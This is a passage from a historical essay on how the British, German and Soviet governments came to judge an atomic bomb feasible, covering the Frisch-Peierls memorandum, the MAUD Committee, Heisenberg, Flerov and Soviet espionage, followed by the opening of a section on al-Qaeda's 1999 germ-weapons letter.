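Frisch and Peierls wrote that the critical size was the only uncertainty, and they asked the government to have a small amount of uranium-235 separated to settle it. The separation method they proposed was in fact just as doubtful. In Germany, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, who had written to the army in April 1939, were already trying the same method with Clusius's support. They gave it up in the autumn of 1941 because it worked far less well with uranium than they had expected.

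The two physicists argued that no shelter would protect a population, so the best reply to a German bomb was to threaten Germany with another. They recommended that Britain start production as soon as possible, even if it never meant to attack with the weapon. If Britain waited for proof of a German bomb, it would start too late, because separating the uranium would take months at best. Reed sees this argument as anticipating the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction. The argument also left officials who accepted the warning little choice but to build the bomb.

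Frisch and Peierls also worried about who else might read the memorandum. All the theoretical data had been published, so Germany might already be working on a bomb. But perhaps nobody there had realised that separating the isotopes would make one possible. In that case, they wrote, any rumour of the connection "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines", so it was extremely important to keep the memorandum secret. Szilard had asked physicists in 1939 to withhold measurements, but Frisch and Peierls wanted to withhold a single idea, which Bostrom would later call an idea hazard. They also suggested that British intelligence find out where Clusius was and what he was doing.

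### From Birmingham to Washington

Frisch and Peierls gave the memorandum to Marcus Oliphant, the head of their department, who passed it to Sir Henry Tizard, chairman of the government's committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard turned to George P. Thomson, the physicist who had warned the government about uranium a year earlier. Thomson formed a committee of leading scientists under the code name MAUD. Frisch and Peierls could not join the committee their paper had led to because they were refugees, so Thomson made them consultants.

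One member, James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, knew Tuve's measurement and saw from it that the estimate of 600 grams must be too low. He also suspected that Tuve's figure was too small, because it was well below the area of the nucleus, so he had the cross-section measured at Liverpool with Frisch's help. By the summer of 1941 the committee had a most likely and a pessimistic value for the critical mass. The table lists both beside later estimates, all as Chadwick reports them.

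| Estimate | Fission cross-section (barns) | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 10 | 0.6 kg |
| MAUD Committee, 1941, most likely | 2 | 9 kg |
| MAUD Committee, 1941, pessimistic | 1.5 | 43 kg |
| Robert Oppenheimer, April 1943 | 1.5 | 60 kg |
| Modern value | 1.2 | 46 kg |

The MAUD Committee's most likely figure for the critical mass was fifteen times the memorandum's estimate, and its pessimistic figure was more than seventy times, but neither discouraged its members. In July 1941 they completed one report on a bomb and another on uranium as a source of power. They wrote that they had started with "more skepticism than belief", but they now recommended work on a bomb with the highest priority. They estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for a first bomb could be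 ready by the end of 1943. They conceded that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, but thought it most unlikely that their estimate of the critical mass was wrong enough to change their conclusions.

Frisch and Peierls also expected rivals, because they thought that their approach would occur to any capable physicist and that no nation would want to be without such a decisive weapon. The effort would therefore not be wasted even if the war ended before the bomb was ready.

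By then the committee had corrected the mass to roughly the right figure, but the cost estimate it gave the government was far too low. Like the earlier error in the mass, this made a bomb look more feasible than it was. The committee estimated that a plant able to make three bombs a month would cost £5 million, or about $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. According to Popp and colleagues, the works at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, cost about $1.2 billion and had produced enough for one bomb by mid-August 1945. The comparison is rough, since Oak Ridge used several separation methods side by side.

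American scientists had been in touch with the MAUD Committee since the autumn of 1940, but for months this made little difference. The committee understood that most of the American effort went into producing energy rather than a bomb. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the physicist Arthur Compton was still writing about slow-neutron bombs. Popp and colleagues find this a strange oversight, given that Americans had attended MAUD meetings.

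Compton's second report, dated 11 July, disappointed Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of the government's wartime research. A few days later he received a draft of the British report. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, an official history, credits this draft with helping the American effort to turn the corner. It contained specific plans, and its authors had high standing with Bush, with James Conant, the president of Harvard, and with Roosevelt. A recipient who can't check the physics has to judge the people who did it, and that may be why the British report succeeded where Szilard and his friends had been given $6,000. It also reminded the Americans that a large part of a research institute in Berlin had been working on uranium since the spring of 1940, so feasibility and fear of a rival again arrived together. (Discussion of the report within the British government probably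 also gave Soviet intelligence its first news of the project.)

Bush and Conant immediately strengthened the uranium committee, and Bush asked Compton's panel for a third report. This one was to cover the critical mass and destructive power of a bomb, partly to check the British results. In October two senior American scientists, Harold Urey and George Pegram, went to England. James Chadwick told them that if somebody could supply pure uranium-235, there was a 99 per cent chance of producing an explosion.

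On 6 November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported to Roosevelt that explosive fission might become the predominant factor in military action within a few years. Compton's panel estimated the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms. Despite this fiftyfold range, the panel thought a bomb was "as sure as any untried prediction" could be.

Conant later gave two reasons why the government had become more serious about a bomb in 1941. The British had concluded that a uranium-235 bomb was entirely feasible, and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence had proposed using plutonium, a newly discovered element that a reactor could make from ordinary uranium. The British report was therefore not the only influence, but the evidence for its effect is unusually good. Conant cited it, and Bush changed course within days of reading it and asked his own experts to check it.

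### Heisenberg's report to the army

A German report already contained the connection that Frisch and Peierls hoped to keep from German scientists. In December 1939 Werner Heisenberg sent Army Ordnance the first part of his theory of the reactor. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) quotes his statements there that enriching uranium-235 was the only way to make explosives several powers of ten stronger than any existing ones, and that the explosion could take place only in almost pure uranium-235.

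Heisenberg reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. He thought that even small amounts of uranium-238 would capture the neutrons, but Popp and de Klerk point out that this capture affects neutrons that have been slowed down, whereas a bomb works with fast ones. He also didn't tell the army how much uranium-235 it would need. He discussed the explosive in only half a page of a 42-page report on reactors, and Popp and colleagues describe what he had in mind as little more than an exploding reactor. Meyer and Schwarz find many equations for a reactor in the report and none for a bomb, though they think he could have worked out a rough critical mass from what the report already contained.

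Popp and de Klerk quote Heisenberg as saying that pure uranium-235, if anyone could make it at all, would need "a quite enormous technical effort". He called this "great luck", which sounds more like a later reflection than something he would have told the army during the war. But he was right about the effort. The single uranium bomb took about two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's spending, and Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built one during the war. Heisenberg judged the difficulty much better than Frisch and Peierls, and his report led to a far smaller programme than theirs.

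Popp and de Klerk put the cost of the German project at about 10 million Reichsmarks for the whole war, which they convert to two million dollars. The exchange rate that Popp and colleagues use would make it four million. Even the higher figure is only one five-hundredth of the two billion dollars that the Americans spent. Germany could have afforded more, since it spent some two billion marks on the V-2 rocket, about two hundred times as much as on this project. Nearly all the project's staff were already employed at universities and research institutes, and they worked in 22 places in 12 cities. The army's head of research used to call the project "atomic nonsense".

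In December 1941, with the war in the east going badly, Army Ordnance began asking which of its projects would produce weapons within about nine months. It soon handed the uranium work back to the Reich Research Council. When Speer met the scientists in June 1942, he concluded that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time for the war.

By then the army did have an estimate of the critical mass. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939–1945. Myths and Facts* (2016), an anonymous report to Army Ordnance in the spring of 1942 put it between 10 and 100 kilograms. Compton's panel had given Roosevelt almost the same range half a year earlier. The two governments had similar figures but reached opposite decisions, so the estimate alone can't explain the difference.

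### Why Germany did not pursue a bomb

Popp and de Klerk believe that the German scientists, and even Army Ordnance, deliberately held back to avoid giving politicians a reason to demand a bomb. As evidence, they cite what the scientists failed to do. In the spring of 1940 Harteck borrowed 15 tonnes of frozen carbon dioxide for a reactor experiment and asked for all the uranium available. A recent calculation suggests that he needed at least 12 tonnes of uranium oxide for a self-sustaining reaction, but he received 185 kilograms. Germany later took 370 tonnes from Belgium, none of which reached the project. In 1942 Speer offered to build cyclotrons, machines physicists used to make and study plutonium, and Heisenberg declined, citing a lack of experience.

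These are odd choices for people in a hurry. But no document records a decision to hold back, and Popp and de Klerk rule out collusion, which means many scientists would have had to show the same restraint without agreeing on it. Much of their evidence also fits a project that its sponsors did not value. In 1941, for example, the army drafted ten of the younger employees at its own Berlin institute, which physicists are very unlikely to have arranged to slow the work.

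One part of the case has since weakened. In 2023 Popp and de Klerk counted the German decision against carbon as a reactor material among the suspicious decisions. Writing with Reed in 2026, they accept newer findings that the German measurement behind it was correct, because German graphite contained more impurities than American graphite. These findings also undermine Weart's view that the Germans had simply got the measurement wrong.

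The historian Mark Walker, whose work Popp and colleagues summarise and dispute, blames wartime priorities. While Germany seemed to be winning, nobody saw much need for a wonder weapon, and when the war turned, the army wanted quick results. In Walker's view, the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had, and whether they tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. In the funding model, the value of success (V) was low for a government that expected the war to end before the weapon was ready. Britain in 1940 had good reason to expect a long war or defeat. The V-2 is hard to reconcile with Walker's explanation because it also needed years of work, though its engineers were improving an existing technology.

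Others think Heisenberg misjudged the physics. The evidence comes from Farm Hall, the English country house where British intelligence interned ten German scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded them. When Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, he did not believe the bomb was nuclear, because he couldn't imagine that the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235. The chemist Otto Hahn asked why he used to say that 50 kilograms were needed. That evening Heisenberg gave Hahn a rough argument that a bomb would need a sphere 54 centimetres in radius, which would weigh tons. About a week later, in a lecture to the other internees, he put the radius at 6.2 centimetres.

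The historian Paul Lawrence Rose took the first explanation as proof that Heisenberg had misunderstood critical mass since 1939. Meyer and Schwarz reply that Rose misread a ratio in the 1939 report, and that Heisenberg was simplifying for a chemist. That may explain the 54 centimetres, but not his disbelief. The physicist Hans Bethe instead concluded that Heisenberg could not have been working on a bomb if he still believed the two-ton figure in 1945. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, warns that the transcripts are a tricky source. The German originals seem to be lost, and the scientists may have known about the microphones.

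Bethe's inference that Heisenberg had never carefully worked out the critical mass seems the safest, since his figures ranged, on different occasions, from ten kilograms to several tons. Popp and colleagues likewise find that nobody in Germany produced anything like the British memorandum, and that nobody in authority asked for one, although several physicists there could have written it. It is unclear from the surviving record whether Heisenberg left the calculation undone because he was reluctant, uninterested or sure that the answer would be hopeless.

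Frisch and Peierls had feared that even a rumour might set a German scientist thinking. Such a rumour eventually reached Heisenberg. At Farm Hall he recalled that about a year earlier an official had asked him about an American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and that he had answered, "with complete conviction", that it was not possible. In another version of the story he had answered that it was absolutely possible. His memory is therefore weak evidence of what he said, but whichever answer he gave, he did not begin work on a bomb.

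### What the wrong number did

Officials could learn from the fission papers of 1939 that uranium might explode, but not whether the weapon would fit in an aircraft or what it would cost. Frisch and Peierls answered both questions. Their answers were far too favourable, but they allowed a government to plan and budget for a bomb. In the funding model, the memorandum raised the chance of success (p) and sharply lowered the expected cost (C).

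The error did little harm in Britain because the first step was cheap. On the basis of the 600-gram estimate, Tizard and Thomson had to approve only a committee and some university experiments, not a factory, and those experiments exposed the mistake. By the time anyone asked for millions of pounds, the estimate was 9 to 43 kilograms, and the scientists who had corrected it were convinced that a bomb would work.

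It is harder to say whether the true figure would have been enough to get them started. The British recommended a bomb in 1941 with a pessimistic estimate of 43 kilograms, and the Americans went ahead although theirs ran to 100. But both could draw on more than a year's work that the memorandum had prompted. Frisch and Peierls had no such work to draw on in March 1940. If they had calculated 46 kilograms and kept their own figures for the separating plant, they would have had to tell Tizard that 100,000 tubes could produce one critical mass in fifteen months. He might still have called in Thomson, but the case for urgency would have been much weaker.

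Like Flügge's volcano, the figure of 600 grams was false, so it was not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. It might still have been the most dangerous line in the memorandum. If a copy had reached Berlin in the spring of 1940, officers who had read Heisenberg would already have known that a bomb needed nearly pure uranium-235. The new information would have been the correct claim that a bomb could work with fast neutrons and the false claim that about a pound of the material would be enough. The German army thought the effort would be enormous, so it would probably have paid more attention to the second claim.

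## How the Soviet Union learned that an atomic bomb was possible

Spies leaked the British findings to Moscow, but not to Berlin. By then Soviet scientists and officials had already come across hints about a uranium bomb from an American newspaper, two physicists in Kharkov and a gap in foreign journals, and the government had done little about any of them. The news of Hiroshima followed in August 1945.

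Soviet physicists needed little persuading about the basic science. In 1940 Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich worked out the conditions for a chain reaction. That autumn Igor Kurchatov, who led nuclear research at the main physics institute in Leningrad, told a conference in Moscow that such a reaction was possible in principle. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, write that the military significance had also become obvious. Few people outside the physics institutes seem to have noticed. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, people generally assumed before the German invasion of June 1941 that nobody could develop an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. It was therefore the politicians who still had to learn that a bomb was possible.

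### A cutting from the New York Times

On 5 May 1940 the *New York Times* printed a report by its science writer William Laurence on the energy in uranium, with a warning that Germany was working on it. By the usual account, George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, mailed the report to his father in Moscow, the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky. *Soviet Science in the Stalin Period* (1986), an article based on the father's private papers, cites that day's *New York Times* alongside a document from those papers. The citation is consistent with the usual account but doesn't prove it.

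Vernadsky can't have learned much about feasibility from the cutting, because he had told the Academy of Sciences in 1910 that radioactivity promised a source of energy millions of times greater than any that people had imagined. News of foreign work would have been more useful to him, and he used it in his appeals in the summer of 1940. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) recounts how he and two former pupils, Vitaly Khlopin and Alexander Fersman, wrote to the Academy and to senior officials about the prospect of German and American dominance in nuclear technology.

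Vernadsky and Khlopin mainly asked for uranium ore. *Vladimir I. Vernadsky and His Role in Resolution of Challenges* (Kuzmin 2013) quotes a note in which they argued that the remaining obstacles to using uranium-235 were technical, not fundamental, and noted that the country had no stock of uranium. Vernadsky presented the case to the Academy's leadership in July and thought he had spoken badly. "The vast majority does not understand the historical meaning of the moment," he wrote in his diary on the 17th, and then wondered whether he was the one who was mistaken. On 30 July the Academy set up a Uranium Commission of fourteen members under Khlopin.

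By the end of 1940 the commission had only 1.5 tons of uranium to work with, and Mellor writes that extracting more cost ten times as much as extracting any other metal. In 1941 the authorities downgraded the Taboshar mine, the country's richest known deposit, a decision Vernadsky called "unintentional sabotage". Mellor gives two reasons why no Soviet scientist wrote anything like Einstein's letter. The Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact with Germany and did not officially regard it as a threat, and the scientists, including Vernadsky, saw nuclear energy as a distant goal that might not be mainly military.

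The Academy might well have set up the commission without the newspaper cutting. Kurchatov, Khariton and the young physicist Georgy Flerov sent it their own plan for research on chain reactions in the same year. At most, Laurence's report gave Vernadsky, an old man with good connections, a reason to press that summer for something the physicists also wanted.

American officials later worried about who was reading Laurence's second article on atomic energy, published in September 1940. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, ordered libraries in 1943 to report anyone who borrowed it. One person who came under suspicion was Edward Adler, who had wanted to read about gaseous diffusion, a way of separating uranium isotopes. By then, if the story of the cutting is true, Laurence's earlier report had been in Moscow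 for almost three years.

### The Kharkov proposal

On 17 October 1940 two physicists in Kharkov, Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel, applied to the Defence Commissariat's bureau of inventions to register an atomic bomb. They had set out to solve a problem that Khariton and Zeldovich had raised in print. A bomb needs more than a critical mass of uranium, which has to be assembled from smaller pieces. As the pieces approach each other, the reaction starts early and heats the uranium, which expands and stalls the reaction. Khariton and Zeldovich doubted that anyone could bring two pieces together fast enough to prevent this.

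*Claim for an Invention from V. Maslov and V. Shpinel* (1940) proposed a bomb in which a sphere was divided into compartments, each holding slightly less than a critical mass of uranium, by walls that absorbed neutrons. Conventional explosives would destroy the walls in less than a thousandth of a second. Maslov and Shpinel thought it would be easy to make a bomb big enough to destroy London or Berlin. They also wrote that the radioactive products would be thousands of times more toxic than the strongest poisons, and found it hard to say whether the blast or the poison would appeal more to an army. Maslov wrote "Secret" on the document by hand because no official had marked it secret.

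The application went to the army's directorate for chemical defence, perhaps because its title mentioned a "toxic agent", and the directorate asked chemists for their opinion. A. Zhukhovitsky, a professor at the army's chemical research institute, replied early in 1941 in *Conclusion of National Institute of Chemical Studies* (Zhukhovitsky, 1941). He cited the same paper by Khariton and Zeldovich and concluded that the uranium would blow itself into pieces too small to explode. He therefore considered the proposal of no interest for chemical warfare, but had nothing against scientific research on uranium explosions.

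His objection was sound for the weaker material that the pair had in mind, because their footnote allowed for uranium with only several per cent of uranium-235, and a bomb needs it nearly pure. But it was wrong as a general argument. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, which is very close to what Khariton and Zeldovich had thought hopeless. Zhukhovitsky also reviewed a proposal by the two men and their colleague Fritz Lange to separate the isotopes in a centrifuge. He judged that it was unlikely to work better than thermal diffusion, the method that Frisch and Peierls had proposed and that soon failed when Harteck tried it in Germany.

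Maslov tried again in February 1941, in a letter to the defence commissar, Marshal Timoshenko. This time, in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) began with engines, which he said would give aircraft, ships and tanks an almost unlimited range, and only afterwards said that uranium could very probably serve as an explosive too. He asked for a special laboratory but did not get one.

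In April, Khlopin concluded that a chain reaction in uranium-235 was possible in principle and would require between 0.5 and 5 kilograms. But as the Wilson Center's *Conclusion of Radium Institute of Academy of Sciences* (1941) records, he found that the bomb proposal had no real basis at the time and contained a good deal of fantasy. He wrote that its authors had plainly never handled large amounts of radioactive material, or they would have known that it can be detected by the smell of ozone. If anyone did achieve a chain reaction, he thought it would make more sense to use it to power aircraft engines. He had also heard that the United States and Germany were working hard on the problem, and he wanted Soviet research to speed up.

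Khlopin's lower figure is almost the same as the 600-gram estimate that had led the British government to form a committee, and even his upper one is about a ninth of the true critical mass. He still advised against a bomb because he was concerned about supply. The Soviet Union planned to produce about half a tonne of uranium salts in 1941. If all of it had been pure uranium and none had been lost in separation, it would have yielded 3.5 kilograms of uranium-235. By Khlopin's estimate, this might just have been enough for one bomb, but no one in the country knew how to separate even a gram.

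The two reviewers rejected the proposal for different reasons. Zhukhovitsky doubted that the bomb would explode. Khlopin accepted that it had a fair chance of working eventually, but objected to what the funding model calls cost (C) and military value (V). The application did not change Soviet policy on the bomb. But Khlopin's commission wanted to build trial models of the centrifuges, and according to the Wilson Center's notes to Lange, Maslov and Shpinel (1940), *Technical Proposal of F. Lange, V. Maslov, and V. Shpinel*, a decree of September 1942 put Lange in charge of enriching uranium.

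### Flerov and the missing papers

In April 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee to control what American scientific journals published, mainly to withhold papers on uranium fission. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the atomic bomb project, says the committee replaced a voluntary agreement that had failed the year before. By the end of 1940, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues, papers on atomic subjects had vanished from the journals.

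In 1940 Georgii Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium occasionally splits without any neutron from outside, so Flerov had good reason to look for foreign work on the subject. After the German invasion he trained as an air force engineer and read what he could find in his spare time. He noticed that the foreign papers were missing. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he concluded that foreign governments had made the research secret because they were building a bomb. He had already been arguing that the country should resume nuclear research, and the missing papers made him more determined, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

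Between late 1941 and the spring of 1942, Flerov wrote to Kurchatov, to Stalin, and to Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science at the State Defence Committee. The letter to Kurchatov contained pages of calculations and a sketch of a gun-type bomb. Kurchatov did not answer. In April 1942 Flerov warned Stalin that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning Soviet work on one. *Georgy Flerov*, a biography by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, leaves open whether Stalin saw the letter.

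When scientists stop publishing, their silence can be a sign of a secret project, but it can also have other causes. Soviet physicists had also stopped publishing on fission by the winter of 1941, and a foreign reader who inferred a Soviet bomb project from this would have been wrong. Most of them had stopped because of other war work. Kurchatov, for example, was on the Black Sea, where his team demagnetised more than fifty ships between late August and 26 October to protect them from German mines.

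Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a reader puts the chance of a secret American bomb project at 0.2. If there is one, papers on fission will very probably stop, say with a probability of 0.9. If there isn't, they may still stop because the physicists have gone off to work on radar, say with a probability of 0.3. Once the papers have stopped, the reader should put the chance of a project at

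0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

Now suppose that a spy brings a detailed report instead. Spies miss a lot, so the chance of such a report may be only 0.5 even if the project is real. But if there is no project, the chance is much lower, say 0.02, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.86 that the project is real. The reader can also check whether the same laboratories are still publishing papers on other parts of physics. If they are, radar is a worse explanation for the silence, which makes the silence stronger evidence of a project.

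Flerov could infer from the absence of papers on fission only that foreign experts thought the subject worth hiding. The British findings, by contrast, covered how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, how to separate it, and what it would cost.

Physicists who withheld their papers concealed some useful measurements, such as how few neutrons pure carbon absorbs, but their sudden silence revealed that a project existed. If everyone had kept quiet from the start of 1939, as Szilard wished, there would have been no run of fission papers to break off, and Flerov would have had less to notice. Withholding the papers late was probably still worthwhile, because the only reader known to have drawn the right conclusion was Flerov, a lieutenant whose letters hardly anyone answered.

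Flerov's letters may still have had an effect. Mellor writes that the Soviet leadership began to consider a bomb in 1942 because of warnings from a Soviet physicist and reports from agents abroad. But Flerov himself had concluded from his calculations that a bomb was possible, and he took the lack of fission papers in foreign journals as a sign that other countries were working on one.

### The leaked British findings

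In the autumn of 1941, secret reports on British and American work began to arrive in Moscow. The British government was then considering the MAUD Committee's recommendation to build a bomb, so Soviet officials could in principle have read, within days, the conclusions that had changed Vannevar Bush's mind in Washington.

The reports did not change the mind of Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police. According to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, he suspected a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive scientific dead end. Kuzmin likewise writes that the Soviet administration at first took the reports for disinformation, and that they did not reach the scientists who could have judged them. Bush had known the people he was trusting, but Beria only half trusted the agents who supplied the reports, and his country's leading radiochemist had just called such a weapon a distant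 prospect.

If the reader of the spy's report thinks that a hostile government might well plant a report on a project that doesn't exist, the chance of seeing such a report when there is no project may rise from 0.02 to 0.25. The report then raises the estimate from 0.2 to only 0.33, which is less than silence did, because a gap in every American physics journal is much harder to fake than a document.

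Beria's doubts eased when more material arrived from John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in the British civil service, and later from someone inside the British bomb project. In the autumn of 1942, Beria sent Stalin a summary of foreign work on the military use of atomic energy and the prospects for similar work in the Soviet Union. It is hard to say how much this summary influenced the decision to resume uranium research. On 28 September, the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy to resume that research, so Beria sent the summary at most a few weeks before the order, and possibly after it.

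Mellor thinks it helped that pressure at the front eased when the battle of Stalingrad turned in Soviet favour. That can't explain the September order, because the Germans were still fighting their way through the city then. It could help explain the second order, which made Kurchatov scientific head of the work on 11 February 1943, nine days after the Germans surrendered there.

The first order required a report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible, and the second required one by July on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had told Vyacheslav Molotov, who oversaw the work for the government, that the bomb was not a weapon for this war. Molotov then showed the intelligence to Kurchatov, who was much more impressed, and on 27 November 1942 Kurchatov recommended greatly expanding the work under a special committee.

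Laboratory No. 2 was founded in April 1943. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, its initial resources included 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes, 30,000 roubles and ten apartments. Twenty kilograms of natural uranium contain about 140 grams of uranium-235. In 1944 the laboratory had a hundred people, including support staff. The leak had thus led to a feasibility study that was well supplied with documents. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that intelligence helped the scientists choose a direction and avoid some mistakes, and they estimate that the effort and resources it saved brought the Soviet bomb forward by about a year. That estimate could be low, because they work for the institute that grew out of the laboratory, and how much credit spies deserve is a sensitive subject in Russia.

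By September 1944 Kurchatov had read another 3,000 pages of foreign material. On the 29th he wrote to Beria about the "colossal" development of the work abroad and called the situation at home completely unsatisfactory. The same day, Beria directed state security to gather more detailed information. Merkulov (1944), in *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, replied that his service was continuing to do so. On 3 December the State Defence Committee put Beria in charge of the uranium work.

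### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

In June 1945 a group of scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, led by James Franck and including Szilard, tried to persuade the American government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. Their paper, the Franck Report, predicted that unless countries agreed on controls, the first demonstration of the weapon would start a nuclear arms race in earnest. They expected this even if the demonstration took place somewhere uninhabited, as they recommended. They thought scientists in other countries already knew the basic facts, so secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years.

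The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August. On 20 August Stalin established a Special Committee on the atomic bomb, chaired by Beria. According to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, the research project then became an industrial effort of the highest priority. A new government directorate took over mines, factories and design bureaus, and Kurchatov received almost unlimited powers. By the late 1940s the work employed hundreds of thousands of people, including construction workers. The American study *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001) describes whole new industries under Stalin's constant supervision. The first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949.

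Franck's group was right almost to the week about when the arms race would begin in earnest. In a sense it had already begun, since Laboratory No. 2 was more than two years old, but the laboratory's two lathes were too little equipment for a serious effort.

After the bombing, on 12 August, the American government also published the Smyth Report. It explained in general terms how the project had separated uranium-235 and made plutonium, but left out the design of the weapon. The report came out only eight days before the Soviet decree, too late to have had much influence on Stalin's decision, and his intelligence service already had more detail than it gave. Shortly before Stalin left for the Potsdam conference in July, the service had produced a description of the American plutonium bomb, which the National Security Archive has published in translation.

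The Smyth Report could still help a Soviet official who wondered whether the spies had been fooled, because he could compare their papers with a public American account of a weapon that had worked. Every other government could also learn from it which ways of producing fissile material were worth trying. Smyth's pages on the censorship committee confirmed what Flerov had inferred three years earlier, that papers on fission had disappeared from the journals because the research had become secret.

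Soviet officials also returned to the Kharkov proposal. In December 1945 the commander of the Red Army's artillery had the application and its reviews taken out of the chemical directorate's archive, at the request of the deputy commissar for ammunition. A year later the military's department for inventions granted Maslov and Shpinel an inventor's certificate, marked not for publication. The physics in the file was the same as in 1940, but its readers now knew that such a bomb could destroy a city, and they may have wanted to know who had told them so earlier.

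### Did Stalin need proof, or a reason?

According to a summary of Holloway's *Stalin and the bomb* (1994), Stalin launched a crash programme only after Hiroshima "showed that the bomb could be built". If so, he had lacked proof until then that a bomb was feasible. The wartime record offers some support for this. Beria suspected a trap, Kapitsa advised waiting, and the orders of 1942 and 1943 were both to find out whether a bomb was possible. A small study makes sense for a government that doubts a project will succeed but can't ignore the chance that it might.

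Stalin's government already knew a great deal about the American bomb project before August 1945. The review *Stalin and the Bomb* quotes Holloway as saying that by the beginning of that year Soviet intelligence had "a clear general picture of the Manhattan Project". Soviet officials must have known that the Americans were spending far too much for it to be a hoax. Stalin distrusted both his spies and his professors, though, and may not have believed the reports until he had evidence that neither could have invented. But the decision to put Beria in charge of the Soviet project came eight months before Hiroshima, which suggests that Stalin's doubts were already fading.

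The other reading is that Stalin needed a political reason to build a bomb and the means to do it. Kovalchuk and colleagues stress the political reason, writing that after Hiroshima the Soviet leaders thought their country was the most likely next target. The means were limited by a shortage of uranium. Kurchatov reported in the spring of 1944 that the theoretical research was finished and that he could go no further without uranium, and a year later the secret police could count only 430 tons of available ore. The deposits that eventually supplied the programme were in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany, which the Red Army reached only at the end of the war. Stalin therefore could not have created a large programme in 1943, even if he had been certain that a bomb would work.

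Wartime scarcity doesn't explain why the Soviet program's great expansion began only in August 1945, however, because the war in Europe had ended three months earlier. The bombings themselves must have mattered. They changed both the estimated chance of building a bomb and the value of having one.

The hydrogen bomb offers a partial way to separate the two. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, draws on papers by the Soviet weapons scientist German Goncharov to show that President Truman's decision of January 1950 to develop this weapon made the Soviet effort more urgent. At that point nobody had shown that it would work. The physicist Hans Bethe later wrote that American work during 1950 had proved every important point of the existing programme wrong. A rival's commitment was enough to speed up Soviet work without any demonstration. (It was also some evidence that American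 experts expected success, so the separation isn't perfect, and by 1950 Stalin had the experience of 1945 behind him.)

The same history shows that Beria's old fear of being misled by foreign intelligence was reasonable. The spy Klaus Fuchs had passed on early American designs for a hydrogen bomb, and Soviet scientists worked on one of them, which they called the "tube", until early 1954, when they accepted that it would not work. The Americans had also believed in the design, and no one had planted it to deceive the Soviets.

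Doubt about feasibility therefore explains the caution of 1941 and 1942 fairly well, and the shortage of uranium explains much of why the programme stayed small over the next two years. The speed and size of the effort that began in August 1945 are better explained by politics. Kurchatov had been telling the government for almost three years that a bomb could be built, but after Hiroshima Stalin faced a rival that had one.

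## Public alarm about germ weapons and al-Qaeda's programme of 1999

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, an Egyptian doctor and Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to a colleague in al-Qaeda about chemical and biological weapons. He said the enemy had been thinking about them since before the First World War, but "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". By his account, people in the West had repeatedly warned that such weapons were simple to make from materials anyone could get.

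Al-Zawahiri gave his reasons for pursuing germ weapons in a letter written a few weeks before al-Qaeda began its programme. Lewis and colleagues base their claim that American concern about bioterrorism led to al-Qaeda's work on germ weapons on this letter. Historians have to infer Stalin's reasons for building a bomb from dates and decrees.

### The computer from Kabul

The message came to light because Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, needed a computer and paid $1,100 in Kabul for a desktop and a laptop. ArtsJournal (2004), retelling his account, writes that thieves had taken both from al-Qaeda's central office on 12 November 2001, the night before the city fell to the Northern Alliance. The desktop, used mainly by al-Zawahiri, held nearly a thousand text documents.

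Other versions differ a little. In Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, a looter says he got the machine after an American bombing raid. In Pita and Gunaratna's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, the seller says it came from the office of Mohammed Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. These stories may all describe the same building, but they depend on the word of whoever sold the computers.

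The files themselves are better evidence. Cullison and Higgins's *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years* describes a letter that somebody typed on the desktop in May 2001. It asked the anti-Taliban leader Ahmed Shah Massoud to grant an interview to a journalist called Karim Touzani. On 9 September two men posing as journalists fatally wounded Massoud with a hidden bomb, and one of them carried a passport in that name. American officials also confirmed that the files were authentic. Fox News says the message about weapons was "apparently" from al-Zawahiri, but later writers tend to omit that qualifier.

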